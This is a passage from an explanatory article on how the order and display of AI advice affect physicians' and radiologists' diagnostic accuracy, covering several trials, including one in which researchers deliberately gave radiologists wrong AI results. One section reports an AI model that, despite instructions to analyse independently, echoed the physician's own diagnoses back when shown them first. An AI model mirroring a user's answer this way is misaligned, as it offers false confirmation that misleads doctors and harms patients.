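Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85%. Those who answered on their own first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's output. The 3-point difference between the two orders wasn't significant, with an interval from about 2 points in favour of seeing the AI second to 8 points in favour of seeing it first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI first (p = 0.026).

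That fits the worked example, because the AI was strong, scoring just under 90% alone. The trial did not report scores separately for right and wrong advice, so we can't tell whether the physicians who saw the AI first also followed more of its errors. When physicians saw the AI second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The AI's answers also changed when the physician went first. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's output included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first and in 3% when the AI did. Everett and colleagues call this anchoring by the AI, and it happened even though they had instructed the model to analyse the case independently. A doctor who enters a diagnosis of pneumonia may therefore get the same diagnosis back, with reasons, and take it as confirmation. Software could avoid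 this by producing its answer before it receives the doctor's. The problem doesn't arise with the dog X-rays, because that AI never received the radiologist's answers.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output ended up closer to the AI, the opposite of Fogliato's pattern of agreement. The study used 82 difficult cases of hormonal and related diseases. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then revised their answers after seeing the output, while three other junior specialists and three residents had it from the start. In 6% to 15% of cases for those who answered first, either the physician or the AI was right and the other was wrong, compared with 12% to 37% for those who had the output from the start. Accuracy was similar, at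 48% to 56% for those who answered first and 45% to 62% for the others.

The groups were very small, differed in experience and were not randomly assigned, so the order may not be the cause. The difficulty of the cases could explain why these specialists changed their minds much more readily than the veterinary radiologists. Junior specialists working alone had the right main diagnosis in only 35% of cases, so they had less reason to defend their first answers. After seeing the AI's output, they corrected 35% to 47% of their mistakes.

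Giving their own score before seeing the AI's did little to protect the breast radiologists studied by Pesapane and colleagues. In the figures AuntMinnieEurope reports, altered AI scores misled them about a third of the time in either order. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because some radiologists who saw the altered score first would have given the same score without it.

Heat maps roughly halved both rates. If Pham and colleagues are right, heat maps should have helped less when readers saw the AI result first. But a heat map may not affect readers the way a written argument for one diagnosis does, and the readings with heat maps always came last.

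Reading first may also take longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis of CT scans for lung nodules, found that AI added an average of 78 seconds per scan when radiologists read first and saved 11 seconds when they saw its marks from the start. Neither change was significant. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per X-ray. But when asked to rate on a seven-point scale whether the AI made them faster, the radiologists who read first gave it 2.5 and the others gave it 4.2. Radiologists whose hospital requires a first reading may resent the AI even if it doesn't slow them down.

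### A box on the image and a result on file

Bernstein and colleagues kept the order fixed and varied how they displayed the AI's result and whether it would be recorded. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They read the set four times, at least a month apart. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and a researcher read it aloud.

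The researchers wrote the AI's results themselves and made 12 of them wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy chests abnormal. In one session, they told the radiologists that the AI's result would not be saved. In the other two, they said it would be saved, and in one of those a box also marked the suspicious region whenever the result was "Abnormal". The analysis includes five radiologists, because a sixth didn't fully believe the cover story.

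| What radiologists saw | Missed cancers that the AI called normal | False alarms on healthy chests that the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results did a great deal of harm in every version. The sessions with a kept result also let us compare the same wrong advice with and without an explanation, which most experiments with boxes do not. With boxes, radiologists missed fewer of the four cancers (p = 0.04). They also raised fewer false alarms, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19).

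The boxes appeared to reduce harm by helping radiologists find the four cancers, even though the AI had called these cancers normal and so put no box on their images. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved effort, which left radiologists more attention for images without one. But one of the three radiologists in the eye-tracking experiment with boxes overlooked most of the lumps that had no box.

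Practice is a simpler explanation, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time. With five radiologists and four cancers, each session also had only 20 cancer readings, so the improvement amounts to two or three readings.

The false alarms test more directly whether radiologists are swayed by a box, because the box marked a region in a healthy chest. Radiologists did not do noticeably worse on these cases with a box than with the word "Abnormal" alone. They also found more of the cancers that the AI correctly called abnormal when a box marked the place (p < 0.001). Both results favour the box, though practice may again have contributed.

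The comparison between kept and deleted results is fairer, because three radiologists had the kept version first and two had the deleted version first. When the radiologists believed the result would be deleted, their false alarm rate was 5.5 points lower (p = 0.03). Their missed cancer rate was 6.3 points lower, which could be chance (p = 0.13). The AI gave the same advice in both sessions, so the radiologists can't have found it more convincing in one than in the other. Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are reluctant to contradict an AI when the disagreement stays on record, since agreeing seems safer if a patient later sues.

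If so, some apparent anchoring is self-protection, and neither a better explanation nor an unaided first reading would remove it. The effect could be larger in a hospital, where the legal risk is real. If the hospital deleted the AI results, it would lose the records it needs to find out how often the AI was wrong and how often its radiologists followed it.
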